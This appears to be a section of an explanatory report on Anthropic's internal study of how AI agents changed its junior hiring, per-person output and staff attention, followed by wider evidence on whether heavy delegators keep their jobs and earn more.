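Anthropic has adopted AI even more keenly than its customers have. In October 2026, Wilmers and colleagues reported that the company was filling a smaller share of its technical jobs with junior people. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, junior people fell from 27% to 9% of new technical hires after early 2025, and from 21% to 14% of all technical staff.

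These percentages are shares of a fast-growing total. The company tripled in size in a year and its technical workforce kept growing, according to *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn (华尔街见闻). If technical staff tripled from 100 to 300 while the junior share fell from 21% to 14%, the number of juniors would have doubled, from 21 to 42. And if the company made three times as many technical hires as before, a 9% junior share would mean as many junior hires as a 27% share did before. The percentages alone therefore don't show that demand for juniors fell in absolute terms, but it probably did, because postings for junior jobs fell sharply after December 2025.

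In an internal survey in April 2026, about a third of machine learning managers and a fifth of software engineering managers at Anthropic said they had hired fewer people because of AI. Co-founder Jack Clark said in an interview that the company now hires more people with long experience because "the returns on intuition are much greater than before", as quoted in The Decoder's *Anthropic doesn't need junior engineers anymore thanks to AI*. However, a company can attract experienced people more easily once it is rich and famous, which would lower the junior share even if Claude had no effect.

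#### Output and attention

Wilmers and colleagues found that output per person rose as agents spread through the company. Engineers produced more code, sales staff closed more deals and legal staff processed more contracts. Code changes saved per engineer reached about five times their December 2025 level. *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a Korean summary, reports that the study compared 192 engineers who had adopted agents with 74 who had not, to isolate the agents' effect. Engineers added much more code after adopting agents, and colleagues deleted or reversed the agents' code no more often than code written by people.

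Following the same engineers over time removes fixed differences between them, such as talent, but not the effect of when they started using agents, which the study acknowledges was not random. An engineer who starts using agents in the week a big project begins would write more code that month even without them.

The main limit on output is now people's attention. Agents spent about 80% of the time in Claude sessions waiting for someone to respond, or 48 minutes of an hour-long session. Doubling the agent's speed would shorten that session to 54 minutes, while halving the time people take to respond would shorten it to 36. Employees now use 22% of their interactive sessions to manage agents, up from 10%, and the median employee spends 20% more time in meetings than a year ago, partly because the company has grown.

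This helps to explain the preference for experienced staff. If few people can quickly tell whether an agent's work is right, a company will pay more for those who already can. It also fits the view of some survey respondents that AI will never be able to supply judgment, although "never" may be too strong.

Outside researchers questioned the study's motives and framing, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says AI Agents Cut Its Entry-Level Hiring* (2026). The study appeared shortly before Anthropic's expected stock market listing, and a company that sells AI to employers benefits when investors believe AI can do employees' work. The hiring figures are still informative because they come from company records and aren't entirely flattering. However, few other employers have unlimited access to Claude and a staff that builds it.

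### Do heavy delegators keep their jobs and earn more?

Heavy delegators were especially optimistic about finding a new job, yet hiring rates in the ADP data have fallen since 2022 across all ages and levels of exposure. Secure employees can go years without noticing the fall, but it affects them as soon as they are dismissed or need to move. Even those who stay may find it harder to win a raise if they can't easily get another offer.

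The evidence on pay is also less encouraging than the delegators' expectations. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the adjustment had come through employment, not base pay. In the 58-company study, 55% of the AI uses with a clear benefit raised the company's output and 19% cut its costs, but only 7% benefited employees directly, according to Huxiu. Delegators could still be an exception. Base pay leaves out bonuses and freelancers' income, and some workers benefit in ways other than pay. One executive found that employees were hiding the ten hours a week AI saved them because they wanted to use the time to walk their dogs.

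In the ADP data, employment growth among 22- to 25-year-olds was about 10 percentage points lower in occupations that scored one standard deviation higher on automation, and the association weakened with age. In Anthropic's survey, however, people who automated more were more optimistic. Both can be true if the people who delegate are often not the ones whose jobs disappear. The executives who now query the database themselves have gained from delegating, at the expense of the junior analyst the company didn't hire.

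None of these studies follows heavy delegators' own pay and employment. The necessary data is split between ADP, which has people's earnings, and Anthropic, which has records of how they use Claude. Anthropic's study of its own staff comes closest, but it tracks what people produce and covers only one company, which is growing quickly.

Anthropic could partly answer this question by surveying the 9,700 people in the linked sample again in spring 2027 and asking whether they still had their jobs and what they earned. Suppose it compared the quarter who delegated most with the quarter who delegated least, about 2,400 people each, and 5% of each group had lost a job. If everyone replied, chance alone could produce a difference of about 1.2 percentage points, so the survey could detect a large advantage for delegators but not a small one. If only half replied, chance could produce a difference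 of about 1.7 points, and the people who had lost their jobs might be the hardest to reach.
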